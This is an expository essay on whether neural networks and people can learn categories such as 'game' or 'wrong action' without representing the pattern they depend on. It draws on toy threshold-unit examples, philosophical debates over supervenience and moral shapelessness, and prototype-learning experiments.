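# Whether neural networks can learn a higher-level category without representing the pattern it depends on

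## Categories, the patterns they depend on, and what it is to represent a pattern

A category, such as bird, noun, game or wrong action, is a grouping that a learner applies to the things it encounters. Whether a thing belongs to a category depends on its lower-level properties, which for an action include what the agent intended and whom the action hurt. These properties are the category's base features, and the pattern is the condition they must meet for the category to apply. Sometimes the pattern is a single feature, such as having three sides in the case of a triangle. Often no single feature is common to all members. A game, for example, need not have an opponent, as in patience, or a winner, as when a child throws a ball against a wall.

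People sort such things easily and often cannot say how they do it. Artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples instead of written instructions, sort them too. The question is whether a learner can acquire such a category without explicitly representing its pattern. An explicit representation here is an identifiable internal state that stands for the pattern and that later processing steps can use. Much of the disagreement is about what "representing a pattern" means.

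### Supervenience

Philosophers call the dependence of a category on its base features supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger, whose copy of an El Greco matches the original down to each molecule of pigment. The copy must show the same arrangement of colours, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. But it is still a forgery and worth less than the original, so authenticity and value do not supervene on the molecules. Supervenience requires that something, whether logic or the laws of nature, rule out such differences, not merely that none happen to occur.

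The idea of supervenience came from ethics. G. E. Moore stated it in 1922 without using the word, R. M. Hare applied the word to moral properties in 1952, and Donald Davidson brought it into the philosophy of mind in 1970. In most uses, the dependence runs only one way. If two lies are alike in every detail, either both are wrong or neither is, but two lies can both be wrong even if they differ in many details.

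The base may have to include facts about more than the item being categorized. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the shapes on a dollar bill supervene on the ink, but being a dollar also depends on who printed the bill and where. Similarly, whether "run" is a noun depends on the sentence around it, and whether riding off on a bicycle is theft depends on who owns the bicycle. A learner that receives only part of the base may be unable to get the category right, however well it learns.

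Simon Blackburn, whom the Open Encyclopedia quotes, called supervenience "usually quite uninteresting by itself"; he was interested in why it holds. Three yes/no features, for example, can combine in eight ways, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide those eight cases into members and non-members. All 256 resulting categories supervene on the three features, including one that somebody drew up by tossing a coin for each case. So if a category supervenes on some features, a complete table from features to category exists, at least in principle. It does not follow that any condition shorter than the table captures the category, or that a learner who gets the category right has anything inside it that corresponds to such a condition.

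### A category with three features

A 1 means that a feature is present and a 0 that it is absent, so 110 is a case with the first two features but not the third. The category is "at least two present". The last column shows a different category on the same features, "an odd number present".

| Case | Number present | At least two? | Odd number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | no | no |
| 001 | 1 | no | yes |
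| 010 | 1 | no | yes |
| 100 | 1 | no | yes |
| 011 | 2 | yes | no |
| 101 | 2 | yes | no |
| 110 | 2 | yes | no |
| 111 | 3 | yes | yes |

The members of "at least two present" are 110, 101, 011 and 111. They share no single feature, since 011 lacks the first, 101 the second and 110 the third. They share a fact about the features taken together, which is that at least two are present. A category is shapeless if its members don't share even a pattern of this kind at the level of the base features. Moral philosophers disagree about whether right and wrong are shapeless.

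A very small neural network can sort these cases. A network consists of simple computing elements, called units, with connections between them. Each unit has a level of activity, called its activation, and each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the activation passing along it. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, and the total determines its own activation. The simplest kind, a threshold unit, turns on if the total exceeds a fixed threshold and otherwise stays off. One such unit, with a weight of 1 for each feature and a threshold of 1.5, sorts all eight cases correctly. Its total is the number of features present, so 110 gives 2 and the unit turns on, while 001 gives 1 and it stays off.

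Training can set those weights from examples. All three weights start at 0, and the threshold stays at 1.5. If the unit stays off for a member, training adds that case's features to the weights. If it comes on for a non-member, training subtracts them.

- The case 110 gives a total of 0. The unit stays off, wrongly, and the weights become 1, 1, 0.
- The case 101 gives 1. The unit stays off, wrongly, and the weights become 2, 1, 1.
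- The cases 011 and 111 give 2 and 4. Both answers are right and nothing changes.
- The case 100 gives 2. The unit comes on, wrongly, and subtraction leaves 1, 1, 1.

From then on, every answer is correct and the weights stop changing. The procedure used the correct answer for each case but no statement of the rule. Current networks have many layers of units and often billions of weights, and training adjusts the weights by small amounts over a very large number of steps. In these networks too, weights change during training and then persist, while activations change with every input.

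Even if 111 had never come up in training, any threshold unit that sorts the other seven cases correctly would also get 111 right. The unit stays off for 100 and comes on for 101, so its third weight must be positive. It also comes on for 110, and adding a positive weight to that total keeps it above the threshold. This is an example of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to generalise from the same examples in one way rather than another. Here the bias comes from the form of the unit and happens to suit the category.

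A single threshold unit cannot sort cases by whether an odd number of features is present. The unit must stay off for 000, where the total is 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. It must come on for 100 and for 010, so the first and second weights must each exceed the threshold. The total for 110 then exceeds twice the threshold, which is at least the threshold itself, so the unit comes on even though 110 has an even number of features. The odd-number category supervenes on the three features as fully as the other category does, but it requires a different mechanism.

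A middle layer of three threshold units solves the problem. Each unit has weights 1, 1, 1, and their thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so they come on when at least one, at least two and all three features are present, respectively. A final unit adds the outputs of the "at least one" and "all three" units, subtracts the output of the "at least two" unit, and comes on if the result exceeds 0.5. The network is easy to build for three features, but learning such categories from examples gets hard as the number of features grows.

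### Emergence and distributed representation

The weights 1, 1, 1 are emergent in the sense that they arose in training without anyone building them in or labelling them. Emergence is easily confused with supervenience, partly because the word "supervene" has changed its meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lloyd Morgan, one of the British Emergentists, used it in 1923 for properties that are additional to their base and arise from it unpredictably. In the present-day sense, supervenience doesn't involve anything arising, so "at least two present" supervenes on the three features whether or not any learner exists. Emergence happens in a particular learner at some point in its history.

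*Interactive Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure* (French and Thomas, 2015) divides emergent structure into explicit and implicit. It calls structure explicit when the structure has its own encoding, distinct from whatever gave rise to it. The paper's main example is the English past tense. Young children say "walked" and "jumped" long before anyone teaches them to add -ed, and in 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland set out to show that a network could do the same without containing such a rule. French and Thomas also discuss a type of network whose internal activations fall into clusters that mirror the organisation of its input. They still count this structure as implicit, because the network does not form the clusters into units of information that it then uses. So a theorist can find order in a network's activations that the network does not use as such.

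An internal state need not be a single unit. *Distributed Representations*, a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart from the same period, contrasts local representation, in which each thing has its own unit, with distributed representation, in which activity across many units represents each thing and every unit helps represent many things. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights leading out of the units active for chimpanzee. Many of those units are also active for gorilla, so the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections remove the association from the part of the activity that all apes share and leave it on the part specific to chimpanzees. The network generalises because the representations overlap, without a separate step.

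A network with distributed representations does not store inactive patterns of activity as such. Its weights allow it to recreate them, and each weight helps to store many items at once, so no item has a location of its own. This makes negative findings hard to interpret. If researchers find no unit for "at least two present", the state that stands for it may be spread over a hundred units. A distributed representation is still activity that stands for something and that later units can use. It therefore differs from a pattern that is merely implicit in the weights, which the network's behaviour follows although no internal state stands for it.

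### Four readings of "represents the pattern"

With the three-feature category in hand, it is possible to separate four claims that people make in the same words.

The most demanding standard for representing a pattern is that the learner can state the rule. A person who sorts the eight cases might say "I look for two or more". A threshold unit can sort the same cases but cannot state the rule. People can also sort correctly without being able to state the rule, as many speakers do when they form the past tense.

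A weaker claim is that some internal state stands for the pattern as a whole. The network for "an odd number present" contains such a state for "at least two present", because one of its middle units comes on in exactly those cases and the final unit takes it as input. In the single-unit network, only the output comes on in exactly those cases, and the output is the verdict. If the verdict counted as a representation of the pattern, every accurate learner would have one, and the question would be settled by definition. Lewis Smith, who works on the interpretation of language models at Google DeepMind, makes this distinction in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He notes that a chess program must at some point have a variable for the move it has chosen, but that this variable represents the decision and not the reasons for it. The weaker claim therefore requires a state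 that is separate from the verdict and that the verdict depends on. Such a state represents that the condition is met in the case at hand, but it need not represent the general rule that the category applies whenever the condition is met.

A network's internal states may also represent only parts of the pattern. For example, a network could have three middle units, one for each pair of features, and a final unit. Each middle unit comes on when both features in its pair are present, and the final unit comes on if any middle unit does. This network sorts all eight cases correctly. It has an internal state for each pair of features, but none for the condition that at least two of the three features are present.

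The least demanding claim is only that the weights conform to the pattern. This is true of the unit with weights 1, 1, 1 and threshold 1.5. It is also true of a unit with weights 2, 3, 4 and threshold 4.5, which gives the same eight answers because its largest single weight is 4 and its smallest pair adds up to 5. The pattern "at least two" is not obvious at a glance from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 4.5.

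The single units and the network of pairs give the same answer in every possible case, so we cannot tell from their answers alone which interpretation is true of them.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Philosophers drew related distinctions well before the current generation of networks. In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983) Daniel Dennett separated explicit, implicit and tacit representation. Information is explicit if something in a working part of the system codes for it, as a formula or a cell in a spreadsheet does. It is implicit if it follows logically from what the system holds explicitly. A learner that stored the rule "at least two" and the fact that features one and three are present would hold implicitly that the category applies, before drawing the conclusion. It is tacit if the system has only the know-how, a disposition to behave in the right way that does not break down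 into stored rules or propositions. (Writers on neural networks often say "implicit" for what Dennett called tacit, and the phrase "implicit in the weights" follows them.)

Dennett argued against the slogan that there is no computation without representation. Smith restates the argument with chess. If a player picks a move by consulting a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how the player picks a move on the mental board, and if the answer is always a further representation, the explanation never ends. At some point the system must do the right thing without consulting another representation. A network could therefore move knights correctly through a collection of circuits and rough heuristics, with no state anywhere that stands for how knights move. The regress establishes that some of what any system can do is tacit, but not which part. A network might have an explicit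 representation of the pattern for "noun" and only tacit machinery for reading it.

Dennett's best-known illustration is also about chess. The designer of one chess program complained of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program amounted to "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked how this could come about and found several quite different ways:

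- The program might consider its lesser pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If its scoring rewards aggression, which suits the middle of the game, few early moves will score well and the queen's turn will come too soon.
- The program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. The early queen is then due as much to the opponents' play as to anything in the program.
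- The program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and carry it out.

Cummins argued that even in the last case, the program executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule of stretching when someone pulls it. To represent the rule, the program would have to be able to use it as a premise in reasoning and revise it in light of evidence. This test is stricter than requiring a state that later processing can read, and very few networks would pass it. But his distinction between executing a rule and representing it fits the single threshold unit exactly.

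The three-feature example has a counterpart to the case of the obliging opponents. If 011 and 100 never occur in a unit's surroundings, a unit that responds only to the first feature will sort every case correctly. "First feature present" is then a proxy pattern, meaning that it matches the category on the available cases but is not what the category depends on. The unit succeeds only because those two cases are missing, and it will fail the first time 011 occurs.

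Systems can thus conform to the same pattern while working very differently inside. To distinguish them, Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, draws on the philosopher Martin Davies, who placed tacit knowledge of a rule between merely conforming to it and storing it as a rule the system looks up. Tacit knowledge requires a causal common factor, meaning one mechanism that handles all the cases the rule groups together. A system that has memorised each input-output pair separately lacks this mechanism but may behave identically. Budding proposes to tell the two apart by intervening, which means changing something inside the system and seeing which outputs change with it.

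In the toy networks, raising the single unit's threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 makes it reject 110, 101 and 011 all at once, because one mechanism was handling all of them. In a network with four middle units that each detect exactly one member, disabling one unit changes a single answer. The network of pairs falls in between. With three features, disabling the unit for features one and two changes only 110. With a fourth feature that is irrelevant to the category, the same unit handles both 1100 and 1101, whereas the memorising network would need a detector for each. In Davies's division, "only the weights conform" therefore covers both a learner with a single mechanism for the whole category and a learner with a list.

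Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. He required inputs of the same kind to share the same internal property, which would route them to the common mechanism, but in such networks the activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that this requirement is too strong, because language models place words of similar meaning close together in activation space, and that closeness can route them to the common mechanism. That seems right, but we would still have to establish for each network whether a common mechanism exists. Budding calls the evidence so far preliminary.

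"Explicit" has a narrower sense in this debate than in Smith's essay. Budding follows Davies in saying that neural networks have no explicit knowledge of rules, because they do not use a stored list of them. Smith counts a direction in a network's activations as explicit if it stands for a feature of the input. These views are compatible, because a network may contain readable states for all kinds of conditions without storing a list of rules. Whether a pattern is explicitly represented depends on the readable states.

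Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, treats the readability of a representation as a matter of degree and ties explicitness to the work needed to get the information out. "The fifth root of 3125" and "5" pick out the same number, but the first leaves a calculation to do. The amount of work depends on the reader, since for someone who knows the powers of five by heart, the calculation is hardly more than a lookup. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) keeps the continuous scale but adds a requirement about structure, so explicitness no longer depends only on ease of extraction.

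Kirsh's measure shows why supervenience settles so little about whether a network represents a pattern. The three features always determine whether at least two of them are present, and in that sense they contain this information, but the computation needed to extract it differs from case to case. With the raw input 101, a reader must still add up the features. The total that reaches the threshold unit only has to be compared with the threshold. The middle unit of the odd-number network already provides the result, which the next unit can use directly.

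Smith doubts that the difference between explicit and tacit matters much for prediction. Anyone can predict what a pocket calculator will do by assuming that it represents arithmetic, whatever its circuits do. Bacteria behave in ways that serve their reproductive success rather well without representing that goal. French and Thomas describe a case in which the difference did matter. One of them, a native English speaker, was teaching his son to read when he noticed that in words like "late" and "home", a vowel followed by a consonant and a final e is long. He had followed this rule all his life, but after putting it into words, he began to hesitate very slightly over "give", "gone" and "have", which break the rule.

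## The philosophical argument over whether a learnable category must have a pattern

In the examples so far, someone could write the pattern down even when the learner could not. Nobody has written one down for "game" or "wrong action", and some philosophers suspect that these categories have no pattern. If they are right, people who learn these categories do not represent the pattern, because it does not exist. Other philosophers reply that nobody could learn a category without a pattern. The two sides have argued mainly about moral categories, but much of what they say applies to other categories.

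### Shapelessness

The debate goes back to a 1981 paper by John McDowell. McDowell argued that however many wrong actions we list and describe in non-moral terms, there may be "no way, expressible at the level supervened upon", of grouping exactly those actions together. The level supervened upon is the level of the base features, which here are the non-moral ones. In that case, nobody could master a non-moral term that covered the same actions and carried over correctly to new ones. To see why the actions belong together, one might first have to understand the word "wrong".

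McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, use tin openers as a comparison. Every tin opener is a physical object, but purpose is not a concept in physics, so someone who thought only in terms of physics would see no reason to group them together.

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, who hold roughly that a moral judgement expresses an attitude to the facts rather than stating a further fact. On that view, an outsider who shared none of our moral concerns should still be able to work out which non-moral facts we react to, and so predict our verdicts. The outsider will fail if wrong actions are shapeless.

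In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen distinguishes shapelessness from some weaker claims. A category is shapeless only if no real similarity at the lower level, known or unknown to speakers, unites its members. A pattern too complex for anyone to put into words is still a pattern, so complexity does not make a category shapeless. Nor is a category shapeless just because the pattern is missing from the meaning of the word. Someone could understand "intrinsically good" without believing that all and only pleasant things are good, even though that might be true.

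Väyrynen found no direct argument for such a strong thesis. McDowell claimed only that supervenience leaves room for it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen found in print was that evaluative categories may be shapeless. Väyrynen adds that, for all he knows, they are not. He also doubts that shapelessness would be special to ethics, since pains, for instance, may have nothing physical in common across the different creatures that feel them.

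The question matters more to moral particularists, who deny that any principles linking non-moral features to moral verdicts capture morality. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains that this seems to commit them to shapelessness, because if right actions shared a non-moral property, such as maximizing happiness, we could turn that property into a principle. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects this reading of his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a more cautious version, on which there may be some moral principles but good moral judgement does not depend on having them. That version is closer to the question about learners, because it concerns what goes on in the person who judges.

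Particularists often point out that a feature can count in different directions in different settings, which philosophers call holism about reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason at all. Holism does not establish shapelessness, because a feature's effect can vary in this way even when the category has an easily stated pattern. One such category is "an odd number present", applied to three features that are each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. The effect of adding one feature depends entirely on the other two. Adding the first feature to 000 gives a member, 100, while adding it to 010 turns a member into a non-member, 110.

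### The argument from competence

The main argument against shapelessness comes from Jackson, Pettit and Smith's *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Tsu calls the three philosophers the Canberrans because they all worked in Canberra. They start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, which he illustrated with games. Suppose that there are only four games. The first and second share a property F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. Overlapping similarities connect the games, as they do the members of a family, but no property is common to all four.

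The Canberrans accept the description but deny that it leaves games with nothing in common, because each of the four has F1 or F2 or F3. They call this a disjunctive commonality, meaning a shared property made up of alternatives joined by "or". The category "at least two present" also has one, since every member has the first and second features, or the first and third, or the second and third.

To show that a learnable category must have some such commonality, they argue from our competence with it:

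1. People learn a category from a limited number of examples.
2. Afterwards they can say of a new case whether it belongs, or that it is a borderline case.
3. There are far more possible cases than anyone could meet, so people cannot have learned the answers one at a time.
4. The best explanation is that the members have something in common and that learners have latched onto it. It may be disjunctive, and it may be enormously complex.

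Some experimental philosophers have questioned whether people are this competent, at least with moral concepts. Tsu sets the doubt aside because both sides in this dispute assume competence. The argument's weak point is its inference that a shared pattern best explains that competence. A critic only has to explain in some other way how people apply a concept to new cases, and needn't show that games or wrong actions have nothing in common.

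### Trivial and non-trivial disjunctions

If any disjunction counts as something in common, the Canberrans' claim that a learnable category must have a pattern becomes trivial. All four games share the property of being the first game, the second, the third or the fourth, and Wittgenstein would hardly have denied that.

Jackson shows how to construct such a disjunction for rightness, in an argument that McNaughton and Rawling set out. We can describe a right act, along with the whole world in which it occurs, in non-moral terms. By supervenience, any act that fits the description is also right. If we join such descriptions for every right act in every possible world with "or", we get an infinitely long disjunction that is true of all right acts and nothing else. Jackson concludes that rightness is a non-moral property, but he accepts that the disjunction may have no pattern, and that in practice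 we may need moral language to capture the similarities among right acts.

Particularists and their opponents generally agree that such a disjunction isn't a moral principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objections are that it contains masses of irrelevant information and explains nothing. One could write the same kind of disjunction for a category whose members were picked by tossing coins, so it cannot explain how anyone learns a category from examples.

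Tsu grants that "F1 or F2 or F3" is not trivial in the same way, because one can seriously doubt that all games share it. A learner who knows that games have F1, F2 or F3 can also check a fifth game for those features, whereas a list of the first four games doesn't help them classify the fifth.

A useful commonality must also exclude non-members. In Tsu's example, if all games have F1, F2 or F3, then they all have F1, F2, F3 or the property of being an instance of nose-picking, but this longer disjunction doesn't distinguish games from other things. The condition must also be defined without using the category. As Väyrynen (2023) observes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, if "murder" means "wrongful killing", then "murder is always wrong" is true but uninformative.

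If we require the disjunction to be shorter than a list of members, whether a category passes depends on the terms we may use to describe it. Suppose each case has ten features, each present or absent, which makes 1,024 possible cases. The category "at least two of the first three features present" has 512 members, and the same three alternatives as before cover them all. The category "an odd number of the ten present" also has 512 members. If we may say only which features are present or absent and join these statements with "and" and "or", this category needs 512 alternatives, one for each member, so the disjunction is no shorter than a list. If we may also count the features present, we can describe the category in a few words.

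Whether a category has a non-trivial pattern depends partly on what we may use to state the pattern, and McDowell's phrase "expressible at the level supervened upon" does not specify this. The same problem arises for learners, because one that can only check whether each feature is present may be unable to learn a condition that is simple for one that can count.

### Other explanations of competence

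Jay Garfield objected that people have limited minds, so they can learn a commonality only if it is short and clear. Nobody has produced a short, clear account of what games have in common, and the Canberrans did not try. They can answer that people may grasp a commonality without being able to put it into words. Tsu thinks they must then explain how anyone grasps something that complex without being able to articulate it.

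The threshold unit that learned "at least two present" from a few corrected mistakes is a small example of such an account. Garfield's worry about complexity is harder to dismiss, because the unit succeeded only where its form suited the category. If what games have in common is enormously complex, we need to know why people would learn that pattern rather than one of the countless others that fit the same examples.

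Dancy and others offer a different explanation, based on the psychology of concepts. *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (Dancy 1999) addresses the charge that particularists cannot explain how anyone acquires moral concepts. The charge assumes that we acquire them from instances, and that the instances must resemble each other in ways that only a believer in principles can accept. Dancy argues that this inference is unsound. In Tsu's account, his alternative relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. On this theory, people pick out prototypical features, which typical members have and others may lack.

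The Canberrans anticipated this reply. They argue that if a thing belongs to a category when it has enough of the central features, then having enough of them is what the members have in common. Tsu (2020) makes two objections in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* First, a prototype is a combination of features that only the most typical members have in full, so it is not common to all members. Second, if a robin and a penguin both have enough of the features, that disjunctive commonality cannot explain why the robin is the more typical bird.

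The objection about the combination seems to miss its target. The Canberrans do not need every member to match the prototype, only to come close enough, and coming close enough is a condition on the base features. If there are five central features and three are enough, the condition is a disjunction of the ten ways to pick three from five. (Tsu writes the disjunction as if any one central feature would do, which makes it look cruder than it is.)

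The argument from typicality is stronger, but it shows only that learners have more information to use than a yes/no condition provides, and the category can still have such a condition. In "at least two present", 111 is the natural prototype. The threshold unit classifies 111 and 110 the same way, but its total is 3 for 111 and 2 for 110, so the total differs with typicality. A yes/no condition omits this difference, which a theory of how people sort birds has to account for.

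Prototypes also brought neural networks into the debate. Dancy appealed to the networks as learners that manage without principles, and Marcello Guarini later trained networks on moral cases to examine the idea. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that when people apply a moral concept, the patterns of activity in their brains resemble each other without sharing any one feature, and he took this to support particularism. As Tsu notes, the Canberrans can accept that the brain activity is shapeless and still hold that the actions being judged have a shape, so a finding about the brain activity does not settle whether the actions have one.

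John Horty's explanation appeals to defaults, which are generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. For example, we infer that Tweety flies when we learn that Tweety is a bird, but we withdraw that inference if we then learn that Tweety is a penguin. On this view, being competent with "bird" means knowing such defaults and what defeats them. Tsu argues that the Canberrans cannot accommodate this, because flying is not common to all birds, and if they allow a "commonality" that some birds lack, they have conceded the point to their opponents.

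But inferring that a bird flies takes us from a category to a feature, while the argument from competence is about getting from features to a category, as when we tell whether something is a bird. A person could use defaults for the first task and rely on something that all birds share for the second. Defaults threaten the Canberrans' position only if we also use them to classify things, with rules such as "breaking a promise makes an action wrong unless some defeater is present."

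Moral judgements often seem to change as new facts come in. The abstract of *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* describes someone who judges an action wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that it saved a life, and wrong again on learning that it cost many more lives. Although the verdict keeps changing, it depends at each stage on non-moral facts. Could a rule include every fact that would overturn its verdict?

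Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge think a learnable category must have a pattern. They accept holism about reasons but argue that practically wise people could not reliably notice what matters if the list of things that matter were unmanageably long. Tsu replies with examples about promises. Keeping a promise counts in favour of an action unless someone extracted the promise by force, though it still counts if the force served to protect innocent people. This rule is already unwieldy, and it still does not cover a promise to kill a friend's enemy or strangle the neighbour's cat.

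McKeever and Ridge could shorten the rule to "unless the content of the promise is immoral", but "immoral" is a moral term. This is acceptable if other rules determine which contents are immoral without using moral terms themselves. Otherwise, the rule is short only because it relies on the category it was meant to explain, as McDowell would expect. Nobody has written out the whole set of rules, so the dispute remains unresolved.

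The number of features that can matter morally also depends on how we describe the cases. Tsu points out that the colour of your shoelaces can matter if you have promised your girlfriend to wear yellow ones. The list is endless if it includes features as specific as shoelace colour, but it may be short if we describe the cases in more general terms, such as promises. Tsu, however, finds it implausible that someone could take a promise seriously and see no moral importance in what he had promised.

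### Shared forms of life

To explain competence, McDowell looks for a commonality among the people who use a moral word correctly, rather than among the actions they apply it to. In his account, these people share a form of life, Wittgenstein's phrase for a common background of interests, feelings and ideas about what resembles what. Tsu gives an example from China, in which an elderly man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees an act of filial piety, but a foreigner may watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still have no idea why they count as pious.

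The Canberrans can agree that one has to live among the users of a word to learn it. The acts those users call pious could still have a common shape, which a newcomer needs local help to notice. Tsu replies that the burden of proof is on the Canberrans, because they say that the acts must have a common shape, while McDowell says that they need not. A coherent explanation of competence that doesn't rely on a common shape is therefore enough to block the Canberrans' argument.

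Saying that people agree about new cases because they share a sense of what is similar to what leaves open how each of them arrives at the answer. It does capture something about learning from examples, since two learners who have seen the same examples will agree about new cases if they share an inductive bias. For example, threshold units trained on every three-feature case except 111 would all classify 111 the same way, but a learner with a different bias could disagree with them.

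The threshold units agree, however, because they all follow a condition on the features. A shared bias can explain why outsiders miss a pattern, but it gives no reason to think the pattern is absent. Jackson allows for something similar. According to McNaughton and Rawling, his non-moral descriptions of right acts include similarities that stand out only because of how people who use moral words respond. McDowell and Jackson disagree less than it seems if the base includes facts about our responses. If it excludes them, the pious acts may be shapeless, but the base then leaves out part of what makes them pious.

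### "Predicates apply because of how things are"

The Canberrans have a second argument, which does not depend on learning. They regard it as a platitude that "predication supervenes on nature", meaning that words apply to things because of how the things are. This is why people ask defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide, and ask those who condemn contraception as unnatural why they allow spectacles. If right actions had nothing in common, they would be what the Canberrans call a mess, and it would be incredible that we applied the word "right" so consistently, and only to them.

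Tsu finds two claims in the platitude. The first is that if two things are alike in their natural features, the same word applies to both unless there is a good reason why not. The second is that if two things are unlike, the same word does not apply to both unless there is a good reason why it should. Shapelessness conflicts only with the second claim. Ordinary supervenience does not support the second claim, because it allows very different things to get the same verdict. The argument therefore needs a premise that a defender of shapelessness does not have to accept.

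Tsu's counterexample to the premise is jade. People consistently apply the word to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure, chemical composition and sometimes colour. Tsu considers it trivial to say that all jade has the property of being jadeite or nephrite, just as it would be to say that all acts of stealing and killing have in common that they are stealing or killing.

By the tests above, "jadeite or nephrite" is not trivial. It is a condition with two parts, each of which covers any number of undiscovered stones. A gemmologist who knows it can sort new specimens, which a list of known pieces of jade would not allow. Jade is good evidence that people can learn and use a category whose members lack a single unifying similarity, but not that they can do so when the members have no finite pattern of any kind. Tsu's other example, "grue", also has a short condition,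 though an odd one. The word applies to things that look green if examined up to today and blue if examined later.

Tsu also asks by what measure the Canberrans call things similar. Jadeite and nephrite are unlike by a chemist's standards but may be much alike by a carver's. Without a measure, the claim that unlike things need unlike words is empty. This may be his most important reply, because it applies to both sides. "Shapeless" also means nothing until we say which similarities count as real. Väyrynen's definition requires a "real similarity" between the members, and people could agree on every fact about jade while disagreeing about which similarities are real.

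### Principles that nobody represents

Both sides tend to assume that a principle plays a part in judgement only if the person in some way consults it. Horgan and Timmons reject this assumption in *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*. They argue against the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that moral judgements generally come from quick, emotional intuitions. In his view, people don't reason from principles, and they mostly make up their reasons afterwards.

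Horgan and Timmons accept that people often judge without reasoning to a verdict, but argue that principles still affect those judgements. A principle may be part of the lasting structure, or morphology, of a person's mind. This "morphological" content shapes the judgement as it forms, although no passing mental state represents the principle. The single threshold unit is a model of this idea because its rule, "at least two", is only in its weights.

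On this proposal, particularists could be right about how moral judgement feels but wrong about whether principles guide it. The Canberrans could also say that people latch onto a commonality without saying that they represent it. But the proposal needs a way to distinguish a principle built into someone's mind from one that merely fits their behaviour. The chess program whose opponents drew its queen out early, for example, fitted a rule that wasn't built into it. Martin Davies's test for a common mechanism would help make this distinction.

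People's explanations of their own judgements are less helpful. If nobody represents the principle, a person who cites it may be right about what produced the judgement or may have made up a plausible story, and would say the same thing either way. Even a rule that fits past judgements need not have produced them. The philosopher Andy Clark, who accepts that moral categories are shapeless, still values what he calls summary rules, because people who disagree can use them to begin solving a moral problem together. Tsu accepts that such rules are useful but points out that they may sum up our judgements without governing them.

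One can also argue from competence to a pattern more directly, without appealing to the best explanation. A learner who sorts new cases by their base features is a finite mechanism, and a complete description of it would yield a finite condition: a case belongs if its features would make the mechanism output "yes". This condition covers cases the learner has never met and doesn't mention the category. So wherever the learner is really competent, the category has a pattern, at least in this thin sense, although stating it for a large network might take billions of numbers. A defender of shapelessness can reply that such a condition is not a real similarity, and that it is wrong wherever the learner is. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that a finite learner could get every case right when no finite condition fits them all.

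"Latching onto" a commonality can mean classifying cases correctly because of it, or having an internal state that represents it. The argument from competence supports at most the first. A person who sorts new games correctly might have an internal state that represents what games share, compare each new case with a prototype, recall particular games that resemble it, or rely on the standing structure of their mind without any of these. Distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence beyond whether the answers are right, such as how long the learner takes, what mistakes they make on unusual cases, and what changes when part of the mechanism is altered.

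## Experiments on how people learn categories they cannot define

Psychologists study how people learn categories from examples by inventing new categories. They then know exactly which examples each person has seen, which is impossible with familiar categories such as birds or games. They can also give a category a centre but no defining feature, and leave the centre out of the examples they show.

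### Dot patterns with an unseen prototype

Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the best-known experiment of this kind, *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, in 1968. It used patterns of nine dots. *The genesis and use of exemplar vs. prototype knowledge* (Robbins, Barresi and colleagues, 1978) describes how to make them. The experimenter places the dots at random in a grid of 30 by 30 cells to form the prototype, the central member of the category, then moves them by random amounts to produce a distortion of it. A prototype and its distortions make up one category. In Robbins and colleagues' own experiments, each dot had a 20% chance of staying put, 30% of moving to an adjacent cell, 40% of moving to the ring of cells beyond, and 10% of going further.

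Posner and Keele trained people to sort distortions of several prototypes until they reached a set standard of accuracy. The prototypes did not appear in training. In the test, people sorted old distortions, new distortions and the prototypes. People in such experiments are usually very accurate on the old distortions and the prototypes, and fairly accurate on the new distortions.

Many psychologists concluded that people average the examples during training, store the average as a prototype, and sort a new example by finding the closest prototype. A stored prototype would explicitly represent the category's centre, but not the whole pattern the category depends on, because the learner also needs a way to decide how close an example must be to belong.

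Posner and Keele concluded in their summary that people abstract information about the prototype very efficiently, but they could not tell whether this happens during training or only when the prototype first appears in the test. The company Psychology Software Tools reprints the summary with its own version of the task.

In later experiments, people tested after several days had forgotten more about the distortions they had studied than about the prototype. This seemed to support abstraction, since people might store both the distortions and the prototype and forget the distortions first.

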